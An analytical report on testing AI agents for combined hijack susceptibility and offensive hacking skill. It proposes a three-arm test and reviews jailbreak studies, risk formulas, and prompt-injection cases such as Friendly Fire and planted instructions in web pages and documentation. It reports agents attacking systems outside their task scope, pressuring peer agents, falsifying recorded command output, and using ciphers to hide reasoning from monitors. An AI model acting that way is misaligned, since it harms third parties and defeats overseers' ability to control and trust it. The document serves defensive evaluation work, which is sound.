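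A risk estimate that multiplied each model's capability by its susceptibility would have missed the unsanctioned actions in these tests, because no outsider manipulated any of these agents. The estimate could also have been very low. On coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker hijacked Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts. In AISI's ranges, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The two rates come from very different conditions, and one agent accounted for much of AISI's total, but they show that a model can be hard to hijack and still use its skills against the wrong target.

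Manipulation is only one way this can happen. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and were very persistent. Anthropic's models were wrong about where they were, and AISI's agents had an unclear limit on what they could do. A risk estimate that includes only susceptibility to manipulation leaves out these other causes.

The OpenAI case includes something close to manipulation. Agents that found the shared messages received requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken these as instructions. Some agents recruited others and pressured them to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. The first agents went wrong without a manipulator, but some later ones may have been susceptible to their peers. An ordinary hijacking test would probably miss this, because its planted instructions come from a stranger and conflict with the agent's task, whereas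 these messages came from similar agents pursuing the same goal.

Experts disagree about how much to blame the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and argued that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators have not authorised. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

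Mitchell's explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, since the prompt was false and set no limits. It fits OpenAI's less well, because ExploitGym's instructions clearly allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Whichever explanation is right, evaluators have to make the test safe even if the agent does something that nobody asked for.

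### Containing a joint test

A joint test needs stricter containment than an ordinary capability test because the evaluators are trying to make a skilled agent disregard its instructions. If the test includes the product's safeguards, the containment has to work without them, since the purpose is to find out whether they fail.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Those changes and the failures elsewhere suggest five requirements for a joint test.

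AISI's cyber ranges used to have internet access by default, but AISI now requires a reason for granting it. In a joint test, evaluators can keep most of what the agent needs inside the test network. They can copy software packages in beforehand, host the web page with the planted instructions themselves, and set up a dummy server in place of the attacker's. Siddik recommends listing every tool, credential and network path, and testing the paths before the run. Anthropic and Irregular would probably have discovered their misunderstanding if someone had tried to reach the internet from the test machines.

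AISI had left the network open because closing it makes a test less realistic. This loss of realism matters less in a joint test than in a capability test, because a joint test compares a manipulated agent with the same agent under open instructions, and closing the network removes the same tools from both.

Evaluators should monitor tests live, with a monitor that can block an action or pause the run, since a record that someone reads the next day doesn't prevent harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unsanctioned actions about three days after they began, and Anthropic found its earliest cases after about three months. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American. The monitor should also keep its logs where the agent can't alter them. In about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that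 Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands, apparently as small experiments.

Evaluators should confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route, ideally by having a person or another model complete it. This is easy when a range has a planted route, but hard for a range like Zero Energy, where nobody knows in advance whether a route exists. For such tasks, evaluators can limit how long the agent works and tell it that reporting failure is acceptable. In a joint test, they can mostly avoid the problem by using tasks that the same model has already solved under open instructions, since they need those results for comparison anyway.

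Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce break-ins outside the task more than a hundredfold. But instructions alone are not enough, since the ExploitGym agents worked around theirs.

In a joint test, the agent is supposed to believe that it is doing ordinary work, such as installing a project, so a prompt listing the machines it may attack would reveal the test. Forbidding all attacks in the prompt would act as an extra safeguard and lower the result. The evaluators can instead write down the full scope for themselves and the monitor, give the agent only the limits a real user would set, and rely on the closed network to enforce the rest.

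In June, OpenAI's staff saw the warning, understood which evaluation had caused it, and let the evaluation continue. By contrast, AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of their alert. Siddik recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for pausing a test, escalating a problem and notifying outsiders. The person named to pause a test needs the authority to stop an expensive run on incomplete evidence, and a short list of events that end the run automatically. That list should include any contact with a machine outside the written scope, even if it looks harmless at the time.

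## Testing offensive skill in a manipulated agent

Even if evaluators know that an agent is easy to hijack and that its model hacks very well when told to, they don't know how well the agent hacks when tricked. A hijacked agent might work as skilfully as a willing one, or it might get confused, grow suspicious halfway through, or run out of time because it is still doing the user's job. No published study appears to have measured how manipulation affects hacking skill, so evaluators have to rely on evidence from other kinds of task or run the test themselves.

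### The missing measurement

Most hijacking tests plant goals that take almost no skill. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted simple goals in a simulated bank and hijacked nine small open-weight models in 82% to 100% of attempts. The results show that the models followed an attacker's instructions, but they don't measure offensive skill, because any model that could operate the bank's tools could have carried out those instructions.

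Some tests from 2026 plant longer tasks. *AgentLAB* (2026) breaks the attacker's task into separate actions and links them to the user's task through plausible intermediate steps, because agents tend to reject instructions unrelated to their work. In its example, the user wants a calendar event added, and the agent also sends an email for the attacker. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) counts only attacks with at least two connected stages that each contribute to the attacker's goal, and notes that most existing benchmarks use single-stage attacks. These tests show whether an attacker can lead an agent through several steps, but a longer chain doesn't make the individual steps harder, and each one can be as easy as sending an email.

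Capability tests set hard tasks, but the model attempts them without being manipulated. Siddik found that the research literature also treats manipulation and offensive skill separately. Surveys of agent security mostly list attacks against agents, while cyber benchmarks measure how well agents attack fixed targets.

### A test with three arms

To fill the gap, evaluators can give the same agent the same offensive tasks under three conditions, or arms:

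| Arm | How the agent gets the goal | Safeguards | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The evaluator asks for it openly | Off | The model's full skill |
| Safeguarded | The evaluator asks for it openly | On | How much the safeguards stop when the request is plain |
| Planted | The agent reads it while doing another job | On | How much an outsider can get done by trickery |

The tasks should be harmless stand-ins for real attacks. For example, evaluators can put a random string on a machine in an isolated test network and give the agent an account that isn't allowed to read it. To retrieve the string, the agent has to find and exploit a security flaw they planted. The string is worthless, and a program can check whether the agent got it.

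A stand-in task can look too harmless to trigger the safeguards. For example, GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. If the safeguarded arm scores as high as the baseline, the safeguards may be weak or the task may not have triggered them. Evaluators can check by adding some plainly malicious requests and seeing whether those trigger the safeguards.

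In the planted arm, the user gives the agent an ordinary job, such as installing a project and running its tests, and the project's documentation contains the offensive goal. The planted text should describe that goal in the same detail as the open request. If the text also supplies a working script, as the attackers did in most of the known incidents, the test measures the attacker's skill rather than the agent's.

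The planted text also needs a pretext that makes the goal look like part of the job. Evaluators should develop the pretext against the agent they are testing, as with any adaptive attack. *Blocking at the Boundary* lets its attacker rehearse on a copy of the agent system and revise the planted text before the real run. This is realistic for any product the public can buy.

The agent should have the same tools and budget for the offensive task in every arm. In the planted arm, it also needs extra time for the user's job, or it may fail just because it has two things to do. Evaluators should also run the user's job several times with nothing planted, because a skilled agent sometimes attacks things on its own initiative, as AISI's incident showed. Those attacks shouldn't count as successful hijackings.

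The same design works for jailbreaks if the evaluator puts the manipulation in the user's messages instead of the documentation and leaves the other two arms unchanged.

Evaluators should record uptake, completion and concealment for each run of the planted arm. Uptake means the agent took at least one action that served the planted goal and not the user's job, such as probing the machine that holds the string.

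A run is complete if the agent retrieved the string. Evaluators should also record how far the incomplete runs got, since a failed attack can still do damage, such as when an agent steals a password and then gets stuck. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) scores unsafe behaviour separately from task completion for this reason.

An attack is concealed if the user has no reason to notice it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes attacks that disrupt the user's task from attacks that leave it intact. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and the agent sends it to both the supervisor and the attacker. Anyone who checked only that the supervisor had received the report would miss the attack. Evaluators should therefore record whether the agent finished the user's task, whether its final message mentioned what it did for the attacker,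 and whether any monitor raised an alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 40% of its runs in the baseline arm. The evaluators then run the planted arm 1,000 times. The agent takes up the planted goal in 50 runs, or 5%, and retrieves the string in ten of those 50, or 20%. Two results follow:

- Joint rate = uptake × completion after uptake = 5% × 20% = 1%
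- Retained skill = completion after uptake ÷ baseline completion = 20% ÷ 40% = 50%

Multiplying the separate scores, 5% and 40%, would have given 2%, twice the true figure.

Evaluators should report uptake and retained skill as well as the joint rate, because uptake can jump as soon as somebody finds a better pretext. If uptake rose from 5% to 50% in this example and retained skill stayed the same, the joint rate would rise from 1% to 10%. Somebody who knew only the original joint rate could not have predicted that increase.

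The safeguarded arm helps to explain the fall in the agent's completion rate from 40% to 20%. Suppose the agent completes 30% of its runs in that arm. The safeguards then account for the fall from 40% to 30% when the request is made openly. The further fall to 20% could come from the manipulation itself or from safeguards that react differently to a hijacked agent. Evaluators who need to know which can repeat the planted arm with the safeguards off.

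A more worrying result would be a completion rate of 5% in the safeguarded arm but still 20% after uptake. The safeguards would then stop most open requests for an attack but allow the same attack when the agent thinks it is installing software. Testing susceptibility to manipulation and offensive capability separately could not reveal this.

Retained skill takes many runs to measure when uptake is low. With ten completions in 50 runs, the true completion rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%, which puts retained skill between about 28% and 83%. Evaluators can get more data by saving each run's state at the moment of uptake and restarting from there several times, although restarts of the same run tend to resemble each other.

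The agent may also adopt planted goals more often when the task is easy. If the 50 runs came mostly from tasks that the agent completes 60% of the time in the baseline arm, its retained skill would be 33%, not 50%. Comparing the arms task by task avoids this overestimate.

### Does manipulation cost skill?

The best evidence comes from jailbreaks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds:

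Jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

They leave out refusals when they calculate jailbroken accuracy, so the tax equals one minus retained skill.

This is hard to measure with truly harmful requests, because only an expert can judge whether a set of bomb instructions would work, and researchers often can't see what the unrestricted model would have written. Nikolić and colleagues instead used harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, and told or trained models to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs to prompt refusals. To check that the rewording itself hadn't made the problems too hard, they also made a version about harmless things like unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

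The eight kinds of jailbreak tested differed widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Showing the model many examples of an AI complying with forbidden requests had almost no effect on accuracy, while having a second model rewrite the request until it got through lowered accuracy in maths by up to 92%. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered the model's accuracy by as much as 26%.

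Agents lost much less skill in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark has 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, that each need several tool calls. Every task has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. When a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks and 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Claude therefore retained about 100% of its skill, and GPT-4o about 94%.

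These results come from a single jailbreak template and fairly easy tasks with simulated tools, so they are weak evidence about long, difficult attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task but did it wrong. When asked for a post encouraging self-harm, for example, it wrote one discouraging it. An agent can apparently take up a goal and still resist it partway through, which is another reason to record completion separately from uptake.

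In the most recent study, from Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared three Llama models, but those models were much weaker.

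This is probably because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The company's researchers conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks to weaken it.

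But the loss was much larger when Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tried nine of the jailbreaks on an agent. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks, which involved calling tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% with no jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak that set up a long pattern of examples. On single questions, the same model had lost between 8% and 15%.

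Part of the explanation is that the agent had to hide what it was doing. Without further instruction, it decoded the request once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would have caught. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the cipher in its reasoning and in its messages to other agents. It complied only some of the time, so a real monitor might still have stopped it. They call the results preliminary and expect that a more careful attacker would lose less of the agent's skill.

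Small losses can also compound over a long task. AISI's range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack. If manipulation made an agent 2% less likely to complete each step, the agent would finish the attack about half as often. The 40% loss is therefore probably a better guide to long hacking tasks than the 7.7% loss on single questions, although biology research is very different from breaking into a network.

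### From jailbreaks to hijacking

All of these measurements concern jailbreaks, and there are reasons to expect different results from hijacking. A hijacker usually does not need a cipher, because the most successful planted instructions look like ordinary work. The agent has nothing to decode, and it may not detect that the task is harmful. If it treats the task as fixing a broken installation, it has no reason to hold back. Hijacking could therefore reduce the agent's skill less than jailbreaking does.

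Other differences make hijacking harder than jailbreaking. A jailbreaker can answer questions and correct mistakes, but a hijacker generally has to put everything into the planted text in advance, often without knowing what the target's network looks like. The agent is also still trying to finish the user's job, so each new step gives it another chance to notice that the work has little to do with that job. For example, breaking into a second machine is much harder to explain as part of a set-up than installing a helper program.

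*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* hints that hijacked models are less sure of themselves. The models it tested usually obeyed the planted instruction almost immediately, but they then chose their words with less certainty than in normal runs and took more turns to finish. This made little difference on simple banking goals. It might matter more for writing an exploit, where one mistake can ruin the attempt, but the study didn't test anything that difficult.

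Until somebody runs the test, evaluators should assume that a hijacked agent keeps nearly all of its skill. The jailbreak studies show that a well-chosen attack can cause almost no loss of skill, and attackers will look for the attacks that reduce skill the least. A company that wants to rely on a larger loss should measure it on its own agent.

### Agents that do security work

Companies increasingly use agents to look for flaws in software, investigate break-ins and test their own defences. A joint test matters most for these agents because they constantly read hostile material and need powerful tools. Hacking is also part of their job, so a monitor can't treat an attempted exploit as a sign that something has gone wrong.

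They may also run with looser safeguards than other agents. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its staff from analysing the attackers' real commands and malicious code. Siddik explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish people responding to an attack from people carrying one out. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders a less restricted model.

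But vetting only shows that the user is trustworthy. A hijacker who takes over the user's agent also gets the user's clearance, which makes the agent another confused deputy. Evaluators testing such a product should therefore run the safeguarded and planted arms with the settings that vetted users get. The safeguarded arm may then score almost as high as the baseline. In that case, only the agent's resistance to hijacking and the limits of its network would keep an outsider from using the model's full skill.

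In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested CAI, an open-source framework for security agents. They asked an agent to examine a web server they controlled, which returned pages containing planted instructions. They tried 14 attacks ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. The agent's job made it easier to fool, because it treated the planted text as evidence of a flaw in the server and followed it up, as a security tester should.

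The planted instructions mostly asked for a single command that would give the attacker control of the agent's machine. In one variation, the agent wrote the remote-access program itself, including code to handle errors and keep the connection open. This attack worked only if the agent could write such a program, so the hijacker used some of the agent's skill. The program was short and fairly standard, and the researchers didn't compare it with what the agent would have written on request.

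Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection, including isolated containers and filters for suspicious web content, and none of 140 attempts succeeded. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they tested the protections with the same attacks they had used to design them. Mayoral-Vilches also works for the company behind CAI. Nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the new filters, and published defences have generally done much worse against attacks rewritten in this way.

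### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of AI companies, published a similar attack on more widely used products in July 2026. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of a real open-source library, then asked coding agents to test the library's security. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, the added documentation recommended a security check that secretly started the attacker's program. The agents ran the check without asking the user.

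The Friendly Fire attack worked on Claude Code with three different models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were running in a mode where a classifier approves commands it considers safe. The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the newer models sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway.

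Friendly Fire measures whether an agent takes up the manipulation, not how much offensive skill it retains afterward, because the attacker's program did all the harmful work and the demonstration ended once the program ran. The brief's account gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The Hacker News noted that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind and that users had to switch on the automatic modes themselves. The second point now matters much less, because Claude Code's auto mode became the default on most plans in August.

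The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own study of auto mode, in which all 720 hijacking attempts failed. Differences in the models or the attacks may explain the discrepancy. Claude Code had also caught a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of another library planted an instruction to delete code. An agent that resists obvious attacks may still accept one that looks like part of its job, so a joint test of a security agent should disguise the planted goal as security work.

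The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its main reason is David C's point that models can't separate data from instructions, a problem it thinks no model update will fix. It also doubts the usual precautions, because agents may escape from isolated environments and people who have to approve every command get tired and stop checking. Anthropic's study of human testers supports that last point.

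Security executives disagreed about the attack's implications. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, agreed that the weakness is structural, because the same attack worked on two companies' products. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI said it shouldn't rule out using AI for defence. Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared. Vaughan (2026) argues in a blog post, *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack. That is compatible with AI Now's result, since the researchers had turned on the automatic mode. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports a more general view among experts that familiar security measures can largely control the risks of AI hacking.

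AI Now is probably right about the weakness, but its evidence doesn't fully support its advice on cyber defence. If the agent had reviewed the library in a disposable container with no passwords and no network connection, the attacker's program would have had almost nothing to steal, and the attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the container. Refusing to use agents would also put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers will keep using them to find flaws that defenders have missed.

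The advice applies more strongly to agents that need access to live systems, such as one that responds to attacks on a power company's network. Nobody can isolate that agent from the equipment it is supposed to protect. How much skill the agent keeps once manipulated also matters more, because an attacker is unlikely to know the network well enough to plan every step in advance.

### Hijacking the attacker's agent

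Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers. For a 2024 Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel placed decoy servers in a test network and planted instructions in the greeting they send to anyone who connects. An attacking agent reads this greeting as part of its normal work. Heckel found the method effective against agents that could already break into simple practice machines, and noted that it could let a defender run code on the attacker's computer. Mantis, a decoy system published by Pasquini and colleagues the same year, works on the same principle. Later systems such as AgentSnare are designed to mislead the attacking agent rather than give it instructions.

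A variation of the joint test can measure how well these defences work. Evaluators run the same attacking agent against the same network with and without the decoys. They leave the model's safeguards off both times, since a serious attacker would have bypassed them. Dividing the completion rate with decoys by the rate without them gives the share of the attacker's skill that remains, so a lower figure means the decoys work better. Evaluators need both rates because an agent that fails when decoys are present might also have failed without them.

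Evaluators should also record what the decoy made the agent do, because some defenses can harm third parties. Attackers often work from computers they have already broken into, so a defender who takes over "the attacker's machine" may be taking over another victim's. Keeping the agent busy in a fake network avoids that risk.

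## Combining the results into one estimate of risk

A company deciding whether to use an agent needs the results of a joint test, along with estimates of how many attacks to expect and how much damage each could do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences. When no joint test exists, multiplying the published scores for susceptibility and offensive capability can rank two models in the wrong order.

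### The formula and its four terms

For each route to harm, an evaluator can estimate the expected harm over a year:

Expected harm = attempts × chance that manipulation succeeds × chance that the agent then completes the task × harm per completed task

| Term | Hijacked agent | Jailbroken model | Measured or guessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the agent reads text that contains an attack | How often users try to jailbreak the model for an attack | Mostly guessed, though logs help |
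| Manipulation succeeds | Share of attempts in which the agent takes up the planted goal | Share of attempts in which the model starts to help | Measured |
| Task completed | Share of those cases in which the agent finishes the offensive task | Share of those cases in which the user gets a working attack | Usually guessed from a capability score |
| Harm | Cost to the agent's owner and to anyone the agent attacks | Cost to the victims | Guessed |

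The completion term counts only cases in which the manipulation worked. It equals the model's completion rate under open instructions multiplied by its retained skill. Multiplying the two middle terms is exact if evaluators measure both on the same agent in the same setting, but errors arise when they substitute measurements from a different agent or setting.

The two terms also have to fit together, with completion measured from whatever point the evaluator counted as successful manipulation. Siddik found published success rates from 24% to 98% for attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads or in its memory, and warns against merging them into one figure, partly because the studies count different things. For example, getting an agent to store malicious text is much easier than getting it to act on that text. According to *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language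 Models* (2026), jailbreak tests also may count anything from a failure to refuse to a correct and complete set of working steps as success.

Evaluators estimate each route separately and add the results. If nobody manipulates the agent, they can replace the first two terms with the number of tasks it runs and the rate at which it attacks something on its own initiative.

Suppose a company's coding agent meets ten planted attacks a year. Each has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent, a hijacked agent breaks into the company's servers 30% of the time, and a break-in costs $500,000. The expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 0.3 × $500,000, or $30,000 a year. But the company only guessed the number of attacks and the cost of a break-in. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the expected harm could be anywhere from $300 to $3 million a year, and better testing of the agent would barely narrow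 that range.

The estimate is more useful for comparisons, because the guesses cancel out. If a new monitor halves the hijack rate and changes nothing else, it halves the expected harm, however many attacks there are and however much harm each successful one does.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covering attackers from amateur phishers to state spies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in and moving between machines. Experts estimate the chance for each step assuming the previous one worked, just as the completion term assumes a successful hijacking.

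Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of these scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate the experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated estimates of how much AI increases the total risk in that scenario could differ more than tenfold, which supports Murray and colleagues' advice against basing decisions on the exact results.

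Murray and colleagues' models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's skill. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying by one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For an open-weight model, that factor is close to 1. For a closed model, the suggestion is too simple, because a jailbreak may give access to a weakened version of the model. The evaluator would then have to lower the completion estimates too.

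### Averages can hide an overlap

Suppose a company runs the same model as a coding agent and as an email assistant, and attackers target each equally often. The hijack rate is 10% in one setting and 0% in the other, an average of 5%. The completion rate after a hijacking is 60% in one setting and 0% in the other, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 1.5%.

That figure is wrong in both possible cases. If attackers can hijack the coding agent and it can also hack, the joint rate is 6% for the coding agent and 0% for the email assistant, so the true average joint rate is 3%. If attackers can hijack only the email assistant, which has no hacking tools, the true average is 0%. The average hijacking and hacking rates are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from them which case applies.

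The true average equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Here the covariance is either +1.5% or −1.5%. Evaluators can avoid the problem by multiplying the two rates within each setting and then averaging, but this requires results for each setting.

A hijack rate averaged across settings can misstate the risk in any one of them. In the hijacking competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts overall. The rate was 16.2% when the model operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it used tools such as email, so it must have been below 8.5% when the model wrote code. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's coding rate was below its overall rate of 0.5%. Yet coding agents can use hacking skill most directly,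 because they have a command line. Multiplying either model's overall hijack rate by an exploit score would therefore probably overstate the risk from a coding agent.

Risk analysts debated how to combine such estimates long before language models. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises a formula that American officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds and the damage. Cox objects that it ignores correlations between these terms. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that the correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks, so the formula can lead to the wrong priorities as well as the wrong totals.

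Their other objection is that attackers choose their targets. Attackers may know things that the analyst doesn't, and if they learn which targets the analyst considers safe, they can attack those. In the two-setting example, an attacker who discovers that the coding agent is both easy to hijack and good at hacking will attack it instead of the email assistant. The relevant rate is then 6%, not 3%. Cox recommends modelling the attacker's best response to each defence. For an AI agent, this means reporting the worst setting alongside the average and asking which setting attackers would target next if the company fixed the worst one.

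Defenders of the product formula had argued that Cox's examples were too simple to apply to real terrorism. Brown and Cox replied, correctly, that one counterexample disproves a general claim, but an example can't show how large the error usually is. For agents, nobody knows whether susceptibility and completion tend to occur together.

### Repeated attempts can reverse a ranking

Multiplication can also fail when evaluators have good numbers for a single setting. Take two models with the lowest and highest hijack rates from the competition, and add invented completion rates:

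| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Completion after a hijacking | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a completed attack in one attempt | 0.30% | 0.85% |
| In 100 attempts, if ability is fixed | about 24% | 10% |
| In 100 attempts, if each hijacking gives a fresh chance | about 26% | about 57% |

On a single attempt, B is almost three times as risky. The risk over 100 attempts depends on what a completion rate of 10% means.

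B's 10% completion rate could mean that it can do 10% of such tasks and will always fail at the rest. A second hijacking then doesn't increase the chance of success, because B either can break into a given target or can't. If *p* is the hijack rate, *q* the completion rate and *n* the number of attempts, the chance of at least one completed attack is *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). This can never exceed 10% for B, however often attackers try, but it can rise to 60% for A, which becomes the riskier model from the 35th attempt.

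Or it could mean that B has a 10% chance of succeeding at any task each time it tries. Each hijacking then gives the attacker another chance, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, and B remains riskier.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task averaged only 18%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on a given task, the two figures would be the same. GPT-6 Astra was much closer to that extreme. It succeeded in 58% of single runs, and its chance of 20 successes in a row averaged 47%. If each run had an independent 58% chance of success, that chance would be almost zero.

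*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar mixture in a smaller experiment. Of the 24 tasks with at least one success in repeated runs, only 12 had a success in every run. Neither study tested hacking. Some hacking tasks are certainly all-or-nothing, since every attempt to exploit an unexploitable flaw will fail. Success on others may depend on whether the agent happens to look in the right file. Evaluators can find out which tasks vary by running each offensive task several times in the baseline arm of a joint test, instead of running more tasks once each.

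They can then estimate what would happen over many more attempts than they can afford to run. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to do this for jailbreaks. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of getting through, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. If attackers have succeeded on a share *S* of the requests within *n* attempts each, the predicted share within a larger number *N* is:

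1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

A low α means that many requests almost never succeed, so further attempts add little. If attackers succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that they will succeed on 75% within 1,000 attempts when α is 0.2, and on 84% when α is 0.4.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that made simple changes to the text of a request did worse than a more sophisticated method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

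Evaluators could use the same method in a joint test by counting a run as a success only if the agent was hijacked and able to complete the task. They would then not need to decide whether ability is fixed. But the method assumes that each request's chance of success stays the same across attempts, so it would underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from failures.

The reversal also depends on the kind of harm. The expected-harm formula counts completed attacks, and over 100 attempts it gives 0.30 for A and 0.85 for B even if ability is fixed. B's figure then comes from a 10% chance of about 8.5 completions. If every completion does new damage, for example by leaking another customer's records, B is worse. If the attacker only needs to steal one secret, later completions do no further harm, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success. A company should therefore decide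 which kind of harm it is concerned about before comparing models.

### What CAISI's GLM-5.2 results can and can't support

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a good test of these methods because it covers offensive capability, hijacking and safeguards against misuse in separate chapters of one report.

| Chapter | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | ExploitBench | Reached 21.4% of the milestones towards a browser exploit |
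| Cyber capability | CTF-Archive, a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges | Solved 39.3% |
| Agent security | Best of 31 public hijacking attacks, for four goals and three kinds of document | Never hijacked |
| Agent security | Automated adaptive attacks, for one goal and one kind of document | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |
| Safeguards | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
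| Safeguards | Ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench | Refused none |

Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The strongest closed models did much better. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and 65.6% on CTF-Archive, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and 70.5%.

GLM-5.2's hijack rate under public attacks was zero, so multiplying it by either capability score gives zero. That result is falsely reassuring because it covers only public attacks, and even for those, a test with no successes can't rule out a low rate. If CAISI had run 100 independent trials, a true hijack rate of up to about 3% would still have been plausible. With the CTF-Archive score as the completion rate, the joint rate could then be as high as 1.2%. The adaptive attacks are more relevant to a serious attacker, but they were tested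 on only one goal, which is too narrow a basis for a general hijack rate.

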